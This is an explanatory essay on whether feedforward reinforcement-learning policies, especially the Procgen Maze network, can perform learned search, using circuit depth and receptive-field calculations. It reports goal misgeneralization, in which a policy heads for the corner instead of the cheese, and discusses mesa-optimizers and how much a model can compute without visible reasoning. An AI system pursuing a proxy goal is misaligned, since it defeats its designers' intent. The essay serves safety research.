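# Can feedforward reinforcement-learning policies search? The limits set by serial computation

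## What would it mean for a policy network to search?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to reward become more likely. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation, often just the picture on the screen, and takes one action. An episode is one complete game, which ends when the agent finishes or runs out of time. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which maps what it has observed to a probability for each available action. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network.

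Some of these networks reliably reach their targets, even in levels that were not in their training. Such a network may compare possible routes and pick a good one, much as a chess program compares moves. Or it may have learned rules of thumb that usually point the right way. Nobody programmed either procedure into the network, so finding out what it does requires examining its internals and knowing roughly how much computation it can do before it has to act.

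### Networks with and without memory

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, from observation to action.

Networks that process images mostly use convolutions. A convolution slides the same small window of weights, typically three by three, across its whole input and computes one number at each position, so each number depends only on a small neighbourhood. A layer usually applies many such windows, and the grid of outputs from each one is a channel. Residual layers add their output to their input, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and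 colleagues, 2023) examines a network of this sort with fifteen convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Roughly halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid.

That network is a feedforward policy: it maps the current observation to action probabilities and keeps no internal state between timesteps, so the same observation always produces the same probabilities. A recurrent policy carries activations, called its hidden state, from one timestep to the next, so it can continue a calculation across timesteps. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design that several groups have since studied. The DRC also runs its layers several times within each timestep.

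### Two games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, sixteen arcade-like games with randomly generated levels. In one of them, Maze, the player is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese. Each episode normally uses a new maze, from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method that leaves exactly one route without backtracking between any two open squares. The agent sees the maze as a 64×64-pixel colour image. All Procgen games share fifteen actions, but only the four directions have any effect in Maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which earns a reward of 10, or after 500 timesteps.

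The best possible policy follows a shortest path from mouse to cheese, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states for its own version of the game. This describes what the mouse should do, but not how a network might work it out. A wrong turn also does little harm, because the mouse can walk back.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push into a corner may make the level impossible to finish. The levels that researchers commonly use have a 10×10 grid with a border of wall, four boxes and four targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the agent receives −0.1 for every timestep, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for completing the level, with a limit of 120 timesteps in most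 tests. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed Maze so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, then placed it randomly at test time. The mouse still navigated unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the corner and ignored the cheese. They call this goal misgeneralization, where a policy keeps its skills outside its training conditions but earns little reward because it acts as though it were maximising a different reward. The two rewards had agreed in every training maze, so training did not favour the intended one. When the researchers let the cheese's position vary within a region around the corner, the policy kept using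 location as a stand-in for the cheese until that region was quite large.

To make "acts as though" precise, they compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment. One treats the path as the work of an agent that pursues some reward $R$, and averages over possible rewards:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$$

Here $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward. The other explanation, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, averages in the same way over "devices", which are fixed policies with no reward in their description. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}$ still exceeds $p_{\rm dev}$ on average. Both sums are usually infeasible to compute, but the researchers could compute them in a small gridworld. A policy that reliably went to the old goal location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent.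 The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere.

This test uses only behaviour. Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralization can happen without learned search, and that their experiments do not address whether their networks learned to search. Mini and colleagues later found that a policy from the same project goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

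### The search criterion

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a test that depends on a system's internal computation. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search through ways of holding water. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer.

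For a network in a maze, the criterion comes apart into four things that an experimenter can look for:

- A represented target. Some activations hold the location of the cheese (or the corner), and changing them sends the mouse somewhere else.
- Several candidates. The activations hold more than one possible route or next move, side by side or one after another.
- An evaluation. Each candidate gets a score that depends on how well it serves the represented target.
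- A choice. The action comes from the candidate with the best score, so altering the scores alters the action.

Finding a target in a policy network doesn't show that the network searches. A thermostat has an adjustable set point, but it doesn't compare alternatives.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) break planning down in a similar way. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They count avoiding or improving a bad plan as evidence of evaluation, so a network that keeps revising a single plan could qualify. It would not clearly meet the search criterion, unless the successive versions count as candidates. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some feature of the agent's future behaviour from its activations.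 A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, experimenters alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective, and they expected it to be hard to judge whether a given network meets the criterion while "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against sufficiency with an imaginary hospital system. A language model writes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the odds that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest odds. This system has all four parts of the criterion, but the essay argues that with enough candidates it would pick an odd plan that exploits the classifier, such as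 an order to clean the operating room forever and never operate. Meeting the criterion therefore does not guarantee that the inner objective predicts what the system does.

On an older view, the mechanism matters much less. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described the intentional stance, a strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Anything for which this strategy gives many reliable predictions is, for Dennett, a believer in the fullest sense. His examples include a chess computer and, as a simpler case, a thermostat. Instrumentalists about goals similarly hold that the corner-seeking mouse has the corner as its goal if that assumption predicts its moves. Dennett is not a plain instrumentalist, because he also held that belief is perfectly objective. The intentional stance takes little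 effort to apply and is often good enough. Realists want to know the mechanism because they expect it to matter in unfamiliar conditions, where a system that computes its actions from an objective should keep serving that objective but a rule of thumb may fail.

### Heuristic, plan and search

Research on planning has the same divide. Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach and looked for signs of planning in performance, such as good results on new layouts and improvement with extra time to think. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted a more exact definition and distinguished plans from search.

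Suppose a mouse is standing at the only fork in a maze, and the cheese is to the northeast. The northern branch runs three squares roughly toward the cheese and stops at a wall. The eastern branch goes four squares east, four north and two back west, and ends at the cheese.

A heuristic picks an action from features of the situation without comparing candidate futures. For example, the rule "take the opening that points most directly at the cheese" sends the mouse north here, into the dead end. A better heuristic also ignores any opening that closes within three squares. It correctly sends the mouse east, but it uses no information about where the eastern branch leads.

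Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the sequence from its activations and changing those activations changes what the agent later does. In this maze, an experimenter would find "four east, four north, two west" in the network before the mouse moved. The network could have produced this plan without comparing routes, by tracing the corridor back from the cheese to the fork, which never touches the northern branch.

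Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. Here the network would represent both branches, compute that one reaches the cheese in ten moves and the other never does, and go east for that reason.

At this fork the better heuristic, the plan and the search all produce the same move, so one success is very weak evidence of which the network is using. If the northern dead end were lengthened to six squares, the three-square rule would fail but a six-square rule would still work, and the same problem would recur with longer dead ends. Behaviour can rule out particular heuristics, but it is hard to see how it could rule out all of them.

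This distinction allowed Taufeeque and colleagues to report a causally represented plan in a recurrent Sokoban agent and still conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. Usage remains unsettled even within one research group, since Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later called the same network a mesa-optimizer in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

### The argument from depth

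Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would favour search. An environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the space of remaining options. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on a network that does $x$ bits of optimization for itself at run time. The rest goes into tuning behaviour directly, and has to cover all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

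$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training favours the $x$ that makes this largest. If each further bit of run-time search costs more than the last, the maximum comes where $f'(x) = N$: more search pays until the next bit would cost training $N$ bits. Procgen Maze brings a new layout nearly every time, which suggests a large $N$ and a strong pull towards search. But Hubinger and colleagues add that $x$ has a ceiling, because a network can do only so much computation at run time.

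For a feedforward policy, depth is an obvious candidate for that ceiling, because search takes steps in sequence. To find out that the eastern branch reaches the cheese, a network has to follow it, and it can't use what lies beyond the seventh square until it has connected the first seven. It also can't compare branches until it has scored them. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, and in a feedforward network the number of layers limits it. The maze network has fifteen convolutions, while its mazes can be 25 squares across, with winding corridors that are considerably longer. The network seems to have too few layers to follow such routes to the end, so it probably relies on heuristics instead of searching. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure to compute quickly to discourage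 learned search, and memory between timesteps to help it. They also speculate that a circuit of minimal depth for a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer.

The argument has two weak points, because some algorithms do a lot of work in few sequential steps. First, a convolution updates every square of its grid at once, so a network could follow the northern and eastern branches in the same layers, and an extra candidate does not necessarily need extra depth. Second, a long corridor does not have to take one layer per square if a network can work out many short stretches at the same time and then join them.

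The agent also acts many times, with up to 500 forward passes in an episode of Maze, but the argument is based on the number of layers in only one pass. A recurrent policy can spread a search over several timesteps, but a feedforward policy starts over at each one. The only information it can carry from one pass to the next is whatever its action changed in the image, which in Maze is the mouse's position.

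## How is a network's step-by-step computation measured?

The argument from depth compares the number of sequential steps a network can take with the number a search would need. The simplest way to estimate a network's steps is to count its layers, but the result depends on what counts as a layer. The maze network has fifteen layers if only convolutions count, seventeen with the two fully connected layers at its end, and more if pooling, which shrinks the grid between convolutions, also counts. In other networks, a single layer contains many operations that must run one after another.

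Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by breaking the whole network down into elementary operations. They want to know how much a language model could work out without writing out its reasoning, but their method applies to any neural network.

### Circuit depth

A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. It can also apply a function to one number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time, so the depth is the number of steps the calculation would take with unlimited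 processors.

A gate accepts at most two numbers, so adding a long list takes several steps. Four numbers take two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two results. In general, $n$ numbers take $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up, so a thousand numbers take ten.

Many different circuits compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the serial depth of a network as the depth of the shallowest one that isn't too large:

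$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with weights $\theta$, $C$ is any circuit that computes it with a number of gates polynomial in the number of weights, and $P$ is any path through $C$. The depth depends on the function and not on how the network was built, so a hundred layers that together only double a number have a depth of one.

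Without the size limit, the definition would allow a lookup table, a circuit that stores the right output for every possible input and finds the matching entry without repeating the network's reasoning. For $n$ inputs, such a table has a depth of about $n$ however long the original calculation was, but its number of gates grows exponentially with $n$. One maze image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, so its table would be too large to build. The size limit matters most for networks that run for very many steps on a short input. The limit is also loose, because "polynomial" describes how size grows across a family of networks and sets no exact maximum for one network with 3.5 million weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that people who base decisions on the measure may want to consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

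Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, since it means ruling out every shallower one. But any circuit that computes the same function, including the network itself, gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network can't perform a task that provably needs more steps than this bound, and it may or may not be able to perform one that needs fewer.

The worked example is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. This MLP has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

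- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies ReLU (one step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (one step, since the multiplications happen together), adds the four products (two steps) and applies ReLU (one step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (one step) and adds them (two steps), which makes 3.

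The depth is therefore at most 9. Widening both hidden layers from 4 units to 1,024 would raise this limit only to 25, because each of the longer sums would take ten steps instead of two.

### The maze network, step by step

The maze policy uses the IMPALA architecture, which has three blocks. Each block starts with a convolution and a pooling operation, which takes the largest value in every 3×3 window and halves the grid's width and height. The block then ends with two residual blocks of two convolutions each.

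Counting the steps requires knowing the number of channels in each block. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives the widths of the standard version as 16, 32 and 32. Cobbe and colleagues also trained versions with two and four times as many channels. Mini and colleagues found 128 channels in the second block, which fits the fourfold version, with widths of 64, 128 and 128. These widths, with a fully connected layer of 256 units, imply about 3.65 million weights, close to the reported 3.5 million.

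Each output of a convolution is the sum of products from nine positions in every input channel, plus a constant called the bias. With 64 input channels that is 577 numbers, which take ten steps to add. With 128 channels it is 1,153 numbers, which take eleven. The multiplications before the sum take one more step in each case.

| Stage | Operations and their steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Convolution over 3 colour channels (6), pooling (4), four convolutions over 64 channels (44), four ReLUs (4), two residual additions (2) | 60 |
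| Block 2 | Convolution over 64 channels (11), pooling (4), four convolutions over 128 channels (48), four ReLUs (4), two residual additions (2) | 69 |
| Block 3 | Convolution over 128 channels (12), pooling (4), four convolutions over 128 channels (48), four ReLUs (4), two residual additions (2) | 70 |
| Fully connected layer | ReLU (1), weighted sum of 8,192 values (15) | 16 |
| Action probabilities | ReLU (1), weighted sum of 256 values (10), conversion of fifteen scores to probabilities (6) | 17 |
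| **Total** | | **232** |

The total depends on how additions are grouped into steps. It would be 247 if every convolution added its bias in a separate step, and 226 if each residual addition were combined with the sum just before it. All of these counts are valid upper bounds, and the lowest is the most informative.

Sums over many inputs take up 181 of the 232 steps. Widening the network adds little to this depth, because four times as many channels add only two steps to a convolution. With the standard widths, the depth would be 202. Cobbe and colleagues found that the larger versions learned from less experience and generalised better to new levels. The extra 30 steps probably explain little of this improvement, since the larger networks also do far more computation in parallel.

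The network's 232 steps don't determine how many squares of corridor it can trace. A convolution takes eleven or twelve steps to compute its weighted sum, whether it needs one of its inputs or all of them, and it can pass information only between neighbouring positions on its grid. The network can't rearrange these steps to suit the maze.

### Comparison with language models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same rules by hand to Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. The upper bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model, which has 26 layers, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 62. The smallest Gemma model has less than twice as many layers as the maze network but about nineteen times the circuit depth.

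Most of the difference comes from the contents of a Gemma layer, which has four normalisations, an attention step that compares the current token (a word or piece of a word) with earlier ones, and a small MLP. In the smallest model, a typical layer takes 169 steps. Sums over many inputs take 124 of these, or about three quarters, much as in the maze network.

The number of weights is no better a guide to depth than the number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that estimates depth automatically, and its estimates for Gemma are about 28% higher than their own. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, which has 91 billion weights, and 11,268 for a Gemma model with about 12 billion. Part of that gap is due to the number of layers, since the mixture-of-experts model has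 28 and the Gemma model has 48.

### How depth grows in different architectures

For comparisons between kinds of network, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the notation $O(\cdot)$, which describes how fast a quantity grows and ignores constant factors. A transformer, the kind of network that Gemma is, has a depth of

$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $D$ is the number of activations that the network holds for each token. Within a layer, the longest sums run over activations or over tokens, so a layer takes about $\log D + \log T$ steps, and there are $L$ layers. Longer texts hardly matter. In the smallest Gemma model, doubling the length of the text adds eight steps to more than four thousand. The count starts afresh with each new token, because the model has to write the token out before continuing and people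 can read it.

A recurrent network carries its hidden state from each token to the next, and its depth is

$$O\big((L+T)\log D\big)$$

Each move in a chain of dependent operations goes either up one layer or on to the next token. The chain can go up at most $L$ times and move on at most $T$ times, and each move takes about $\log D$ steps. When $T$ is much larger than $L$, doubling the length of the text nearly doubles the depth.

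For a policy, $T$ can stand for timesteps instead of tokens. A feedforward policy then has the same depth at timestep 500 as at timestep 1, while the maximum depth of a recurrent policy grows throughout the episode. It grows faster if the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer, as in the DRC. A chain of operations can then go through all the layers again on every pass, so depth grows with $L$ multiplied by the number of passes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the same product for language models that reason in activations without writing tokens. These formulas give the maximum serial depth, and a trained network may use much less.

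### Does planning need many sequential steps?

An upper bound on a network's depth can show that the network cannot do a task only if the task's minimum depth is known. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or depth problems require, provides something close to such a minimum for planning.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that planning in a Markov decision process is P-complete, whether the process runs for a fixed number of steps or forever. A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning with a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads from each state, and rewards. Planning means finding the policy with the highest expected reward. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to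 speed up with more processors, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. "Fast" here means using a circuit with a polynomial number of gates and a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size.

Most theorists believe that some problems in P have no fast parallel method, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, solving planning problems in general requires a depth that grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

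The inference doesn't carry over to mazes, because the hardness comes from averaging over uncertain outcomes. Maze is deterministic, meaning that each action always has the same result, so a mouse that steps towards an open square always arrives there. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that planning in deterministic processes can be done very fast in parallel.

Even for uncertain processes, the result concerns the worst case as problems grow without limit. Most instances could still be easy. The result also gives no minimum depth for any particular size, so it does not show whether 232 steps are enough for a 25×25 maze.

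Sokoban is also deterministic, but the fast method is much less useful there because it works on a list of all the states. A maze has at most a few hundred states, one for each open square. In a 10×10 Sokoban level with a border of wall, four boxes can stand on the 64 inner squares in 635,376 ways, and the player can stand on any of the other 60. That makes up to about 38 million states, or fewer if there are inner walls. The input picture has only a hundred squares, and a network can't hold an activation for every state.

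### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that progress on many important problems, including decision-making and physical simulation, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth (bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size) can solve it, and inherently serial otherwise. Like the hardness result for planning, their argument assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial.

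Some measures of depth use circuits with majority gates, which accept any number of inputs and output 1 if more than half of them are 1. Adding up many inputs then adds very little depth, including the sums that make up most of the maze network's 232 steps, so a network's depth stays roughly proportional to its number of layers. The choice of gates makes little difference to questions about growth, but a depth figure for a single network can't be interpreted unless the gates are specified.

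Liu and colleagues constructed an environment to show that acting well can be inherently serial. The agent sees two circuits of AND and OR gates, with their inputs filled in. One can be any circuit that alternates the two kinds of gate, and the other is a simple chain of known length. When the agent picks a gate from one circuit, the other circuit disappears, and the agent can then pick more gates from the circuit that remains. If every gate it picked outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise it gets no reward.

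To make a good first choice, the agent must estimate how deep the 1s reach in the first circuit. An experimenter could offer the agent chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at the same time, and get an estimate from the length at which the agent starts to prefer the chain. Earlier work had proved that estimating this depth even to within a constant factor is P-complete. A parallel policy that always earned some fixed fraction of the best possible reward would therefore provide a parallel method for a P-complete problem. If P-complete problems have no parallel method, as assumed, no such policy exists. For any parallel policy and any fraction, however small, the policy earns less than that fraction of the best reward in some version of the environment.

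This environment is also deterministic, and it is hard for the same reason as Sokoban. Its states are sets of chosen gates, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit the agent sees. Maze has few states, so finding a route in it counts as a parallel problem by Liu and colleagues' definition. The theorem therefore can't show that a feedforward policy has to rely on heuristics in Maze.

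Liu and colleagues list several other limits. A parallel method may solve most instances that occur in practice, or give good enough answers. Long, sequential training can also do the slow work in advance and find a good policy that runs quickly. That helps less when every episode has a new layout, as in Maze, because the route can't be worked out during training. They add that for problems harder than P, the amount of computation matters more than its order, and Sokoban in general probably belongs in that group.

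### Evidence from deeper networks

Liu and colleagues support the hypothesis with two comparisons from reinforcement learning. The first uses Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides. The programs combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one after another and uses the results to choose a move. At every level of training, the programs played better when the search could explore more positions, and only those that searched during the game reached perfect play. The Hex result doesn't compare deeper networks with wider ones, and it can't isolate the effect of sequential steps because exploring more positions also increases total computation.

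The second comparison does test depth against width. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach commanded goals without demonstrations or rewards. They scored each policy by how many of 1,000 timesteps the robot spent near its goal. Networks with 8 layers of 256 units beat the widest networks they tried, which had 4 layers of 2,048 units, in all three environments where they compared the two, including Humanoid, where a simulated person has to move to a target. Liu and colleagues give the width of the widest networks as 4,096 units. By the circuit measure, going from 256 to 2,048 units adds three steps to each sum, while doubling the layers doubles the number of sums in the chain.

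Increasing the depth from 4 layers to 64 raised the Humanoid score from 12.6 to 649. In a maze where a four-legged robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, the score rose from 11.4 to 286. Wang and colleagues also examined the critic, the network that estimates how promising each action is. With 4 layers, the critic appeared to rate positions by straight-line distance to the goal, even when a wall stood in between. With 64 layers, its ratings followed the open path around the wall.

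The maze in that experiment, however, had a fixed layout that the deeper critic learned during training, and the robot didn't receive a picture of it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a policy that has to find its way through an unfamiliar maze in one forward pass.

Some of the benefit also came from better exploration. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, gathered by a third network. When the third network was shallow, both learners did badly. When it was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so depth helped even with the same data.

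The gains also depended on the training method. Three other widely used algorithms did not improve with more than 4 layers. When Wang and colleagues used their own method to train on previously recorded data, performance fell sharply in two of three environments as depth rose from 4 to 64 layers. A deeper network can carry out longer chains of computation, but training doesn't always produce a network that uses them.

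## How far can information travel through a maze in the Procgen network?

A convolution passes information only between neighbouring positions, so how much of a maze the network can trace depends on how far each layer reaches across the image. This distance grows as pooling makes the grid coarser.

### The network's layers

Espeholt and colleagues designed the IMPALA network in 2018 for agents that learn from images. Each of its three blocks has a convolution, a pooling operation and four residual convolutions (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025, *Impoola*). The pooling windows are three positions wide and two positions apart, as in duo-ai's published implementation, *Source code for duo_ai.models.impala*. Pooling therefore reduces the 64×64 picture to a 32×32 grid in the first block, 16×16 in the second and 8×8 in the third. Zeros around the border of each grid let the windows fit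 at the edges.

After the last block, the network flattens the 8,192 numbers on the 8×8 grid into one list. The first fully connected (dense) layer computes 256 weighted sums of this list. The network uses these sums to produce the action scores and an estimate of future reward, which is used only in training.

Cobbe and colleagues found that adding earlier frames to the current one made little difference to performance in Procgen. In Maze, a single frame shows the walls, the mouse and the cheese.

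### The receptive field

The receptive field of an activation is the part of the input image that can affect it. An activation in the first convolution depends on a 3×3-pixel patch. Each activation in the next layer depends on several of those patches, so its receptive field is wider.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for the width. If layer $l$ has windows of width $k_l$ and places them $s_l$ positions apart, then after $L$ layers the width in pixels is

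$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions on the grid that layer $l$ reads. It starts at 1 and doubles with each pooling layer. Every convolution and pooling window in this network is three positions wide, so each one adds twice the current distance to the receptive field. ReLU and addition work on one position at a time, so they don't enlarge it.

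The residual shortcuts create many paths through the network, some of which skip convolutions. The receptive field is as wide as the widest path allows, so the calculation uses the path that goes through every convolution. The running total is:

- Block 1: the convolution and the pooling add 2 pixels each, which makes 5. The distance between positions is now 2 pixels, so the four residual convolutions add 4 each, which makes 21.
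- Block 2: the convolution and the pooling add 4 each, which makes 29. The distance is now 4 pixels. The first residual block adds 16, which makes 45, and the second adds another 16, which makes 61.
- Block 3: the convolution and the pooling add 8 each, which makes 77. The distance is now 8 pixels, and the four residual convolutions add 16 each, which makes 141.

The largest mazes have 25 squares along each side, so one square is 64/25 = 2.56 pixels wide. Padding extends smaller mazes to the same 25×25 grid, so their squares are the same size. A field 45 pixels wide extends 22 pixels from its centre in each direction, or about 8.6 squares.

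| Point in the network | Grid | Receptive field (pixels) | Reach each way (squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 1 | 32×32 | 21 | 3.9 |
| Block 2, before pooling | 32×32 | 25 | 4.7 |
| Block 2, after pooling | 16×16 | 29 | 5.5 |
| Block 2, first residual block | 16×16 | 45 | 8.6 |
| End of block 2 | 16×16 | 61 | 11.7 |
| Block 3, first residual block | 8×8 | 109 | 21.1 |
| End of block 3 | 8×8 | 141 | 27.3 |

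The eleven cheese-tracking channels are in the first residual block of block 2. At that point, an activation over the mouse cannot depend on cheese more than about nine squares away horizontally or vertically. If the cheese is on the far side of a large maze, the network can only relate the two positions in the seven remaining convolutions or in the dense layers. By the end of block 3, the receptive field extends 70 pixels each way, which is more than the width of the picture, so every activation there can depend on every square of the maze.

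### What a corner pixel can affect

The same calculation, run in reverse, shows which activations a pixel can affect. In a footnote to the online version of their study, Mini and colleagues state that pixels in the top-left corner can affect only 5 × 5 = 25 of the 256 positions in a channel at the cheese-tracking layer, and that cheese in the middle of the picture would affect 10 × 10 = 100. They explain that convolutions pass messages one "square" at a time, and that the network has no dense layer or attention until the end. These squares are grid positions, which are about 1.6 maze squares apart at this layer.

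The table gives slightly larger numbers than the footnote. Positions at this layer are 4 pixels apart, and each one reaches 22 pixels, so a pixel in the corner can affect the first six positions in each direction, 36 in total. A pixel in the middle can affect 11 × 11 = 121. The footnote's counts exactly match the calculation for pooling windows two pixels wide, which would reduce the field from 45 pixels to 42. They could also come from measured activations, since a pixel at the edge of a pooling window changes the result only if it affects the largest value. The difference is about one grid position.

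Both counts support the footnote's main point, which is that halfway through the network, a channel's activations for one part of the maze depend mostly on that part. Mini and colleagues use this to interpret an experiment in which they replaced the cheese-tracking activations with activations from a different maze with its cheese in the same place. The mouse's behaviour changed little. They argue that if activations far from the cheese had mattered, the replacement would have brought in information about the wrong walls and probably changed the behaviour more.

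### Tracing a corridor

The receptive field limits how far information can travel in a straight line, regardless of walls. A network can detect cheese on the other side of a wall as easily as cheese at the end of an open corridor. To determine which opening leads to the cheese, it needs information about which squares connect.

Flood fill is the simplest way to find out. It marks the starting square, then the open squares next to it, then the open squares next to those, and continues until it reaches the target. A convolution followed by ReLU can do one round of this. Suppose one channel $f$ is positive at every position that the fill has reached and zero elsewhere, and another channel $w$ is 1 on walls and 0 on open squares. The next round is

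$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(f(x) + \sum_{y \text{ next to } x} f(y) - M\,w(x)\Big)$$

where $y$ runs over the four neighbours of $x$, and $M$ is larger than the sum in front of it can ever be. An open position becomes positive if the fill has already reached it or one of its neighbours. A wall position always gets zero. The fill spreads along all corridors at once, but every further square along a corridor takes another round.

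This works on the 32×32 grid because positions are 2 pixels apart and squares are 2.56 pixels wide, so every row and column of squares has at least one position of its own, and neighbouring positions never have a whole wall between them. The network has six convolutions before its second pooling, one on the full picture and five on the 32×32 grid. Together with the first pooling, they can carry information up to 4.7 squares.

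The second pooling then merges neighbouring squares, leaving a 16×16 grid with fewer positions across than the maze has columns. For example, the positions at pixels 4 and 8 lie in columns 1 and 3, counting from zero, and no position lies in column 2, so the fill described above would jump over a wall there. To continue correctly, the network would have to use different channels to record which squares near each position are open and which the fill has reached. This is possible in principle, since the network has 128 channels on this grid, but training would have to find a much more complicated rule. On the 8×8 grid, each position stands for roughly three squares by three.

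Pooling is also a poor way to spread a fill, because it takes the largest value in a window even if the window contains a wall.

### The path-length budget

The path-length budget is the number of corridor squares the network can trace in one forward pass using a given procedure. Two versions of flood fill give a range for this budget.

In the strict version, only convolutions advance the fill, each by at most one square. The first convolution covers 1 pixel and the next five cover 2 pixels each, for a total of 11 pixels, or 4.3 squares. The nine convolutions after the second pooling add at most nine more squares, so the fill can travel at most about 13 squares.

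In the generous version, every convolution and every pooling advances the fill by a full grid position along the corridor, however coarse the grid, and the channels encode all the squares that each position covers. The fill can then travel the full reach of 27 squares. This version assumes that no layer is needed for anything else, although the first layers also have to distinguish walls, corridors, mouse and cheese by colour.

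The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. In a 25×25 maze, a route from there to the top-right corner takes at least 48 moves, 24 east and 24 north. The policy that Mini and colleagues mainly study was trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 region, whose nearest square is at least 40 moves from the start. Both versions of the budget are too small for these routes.

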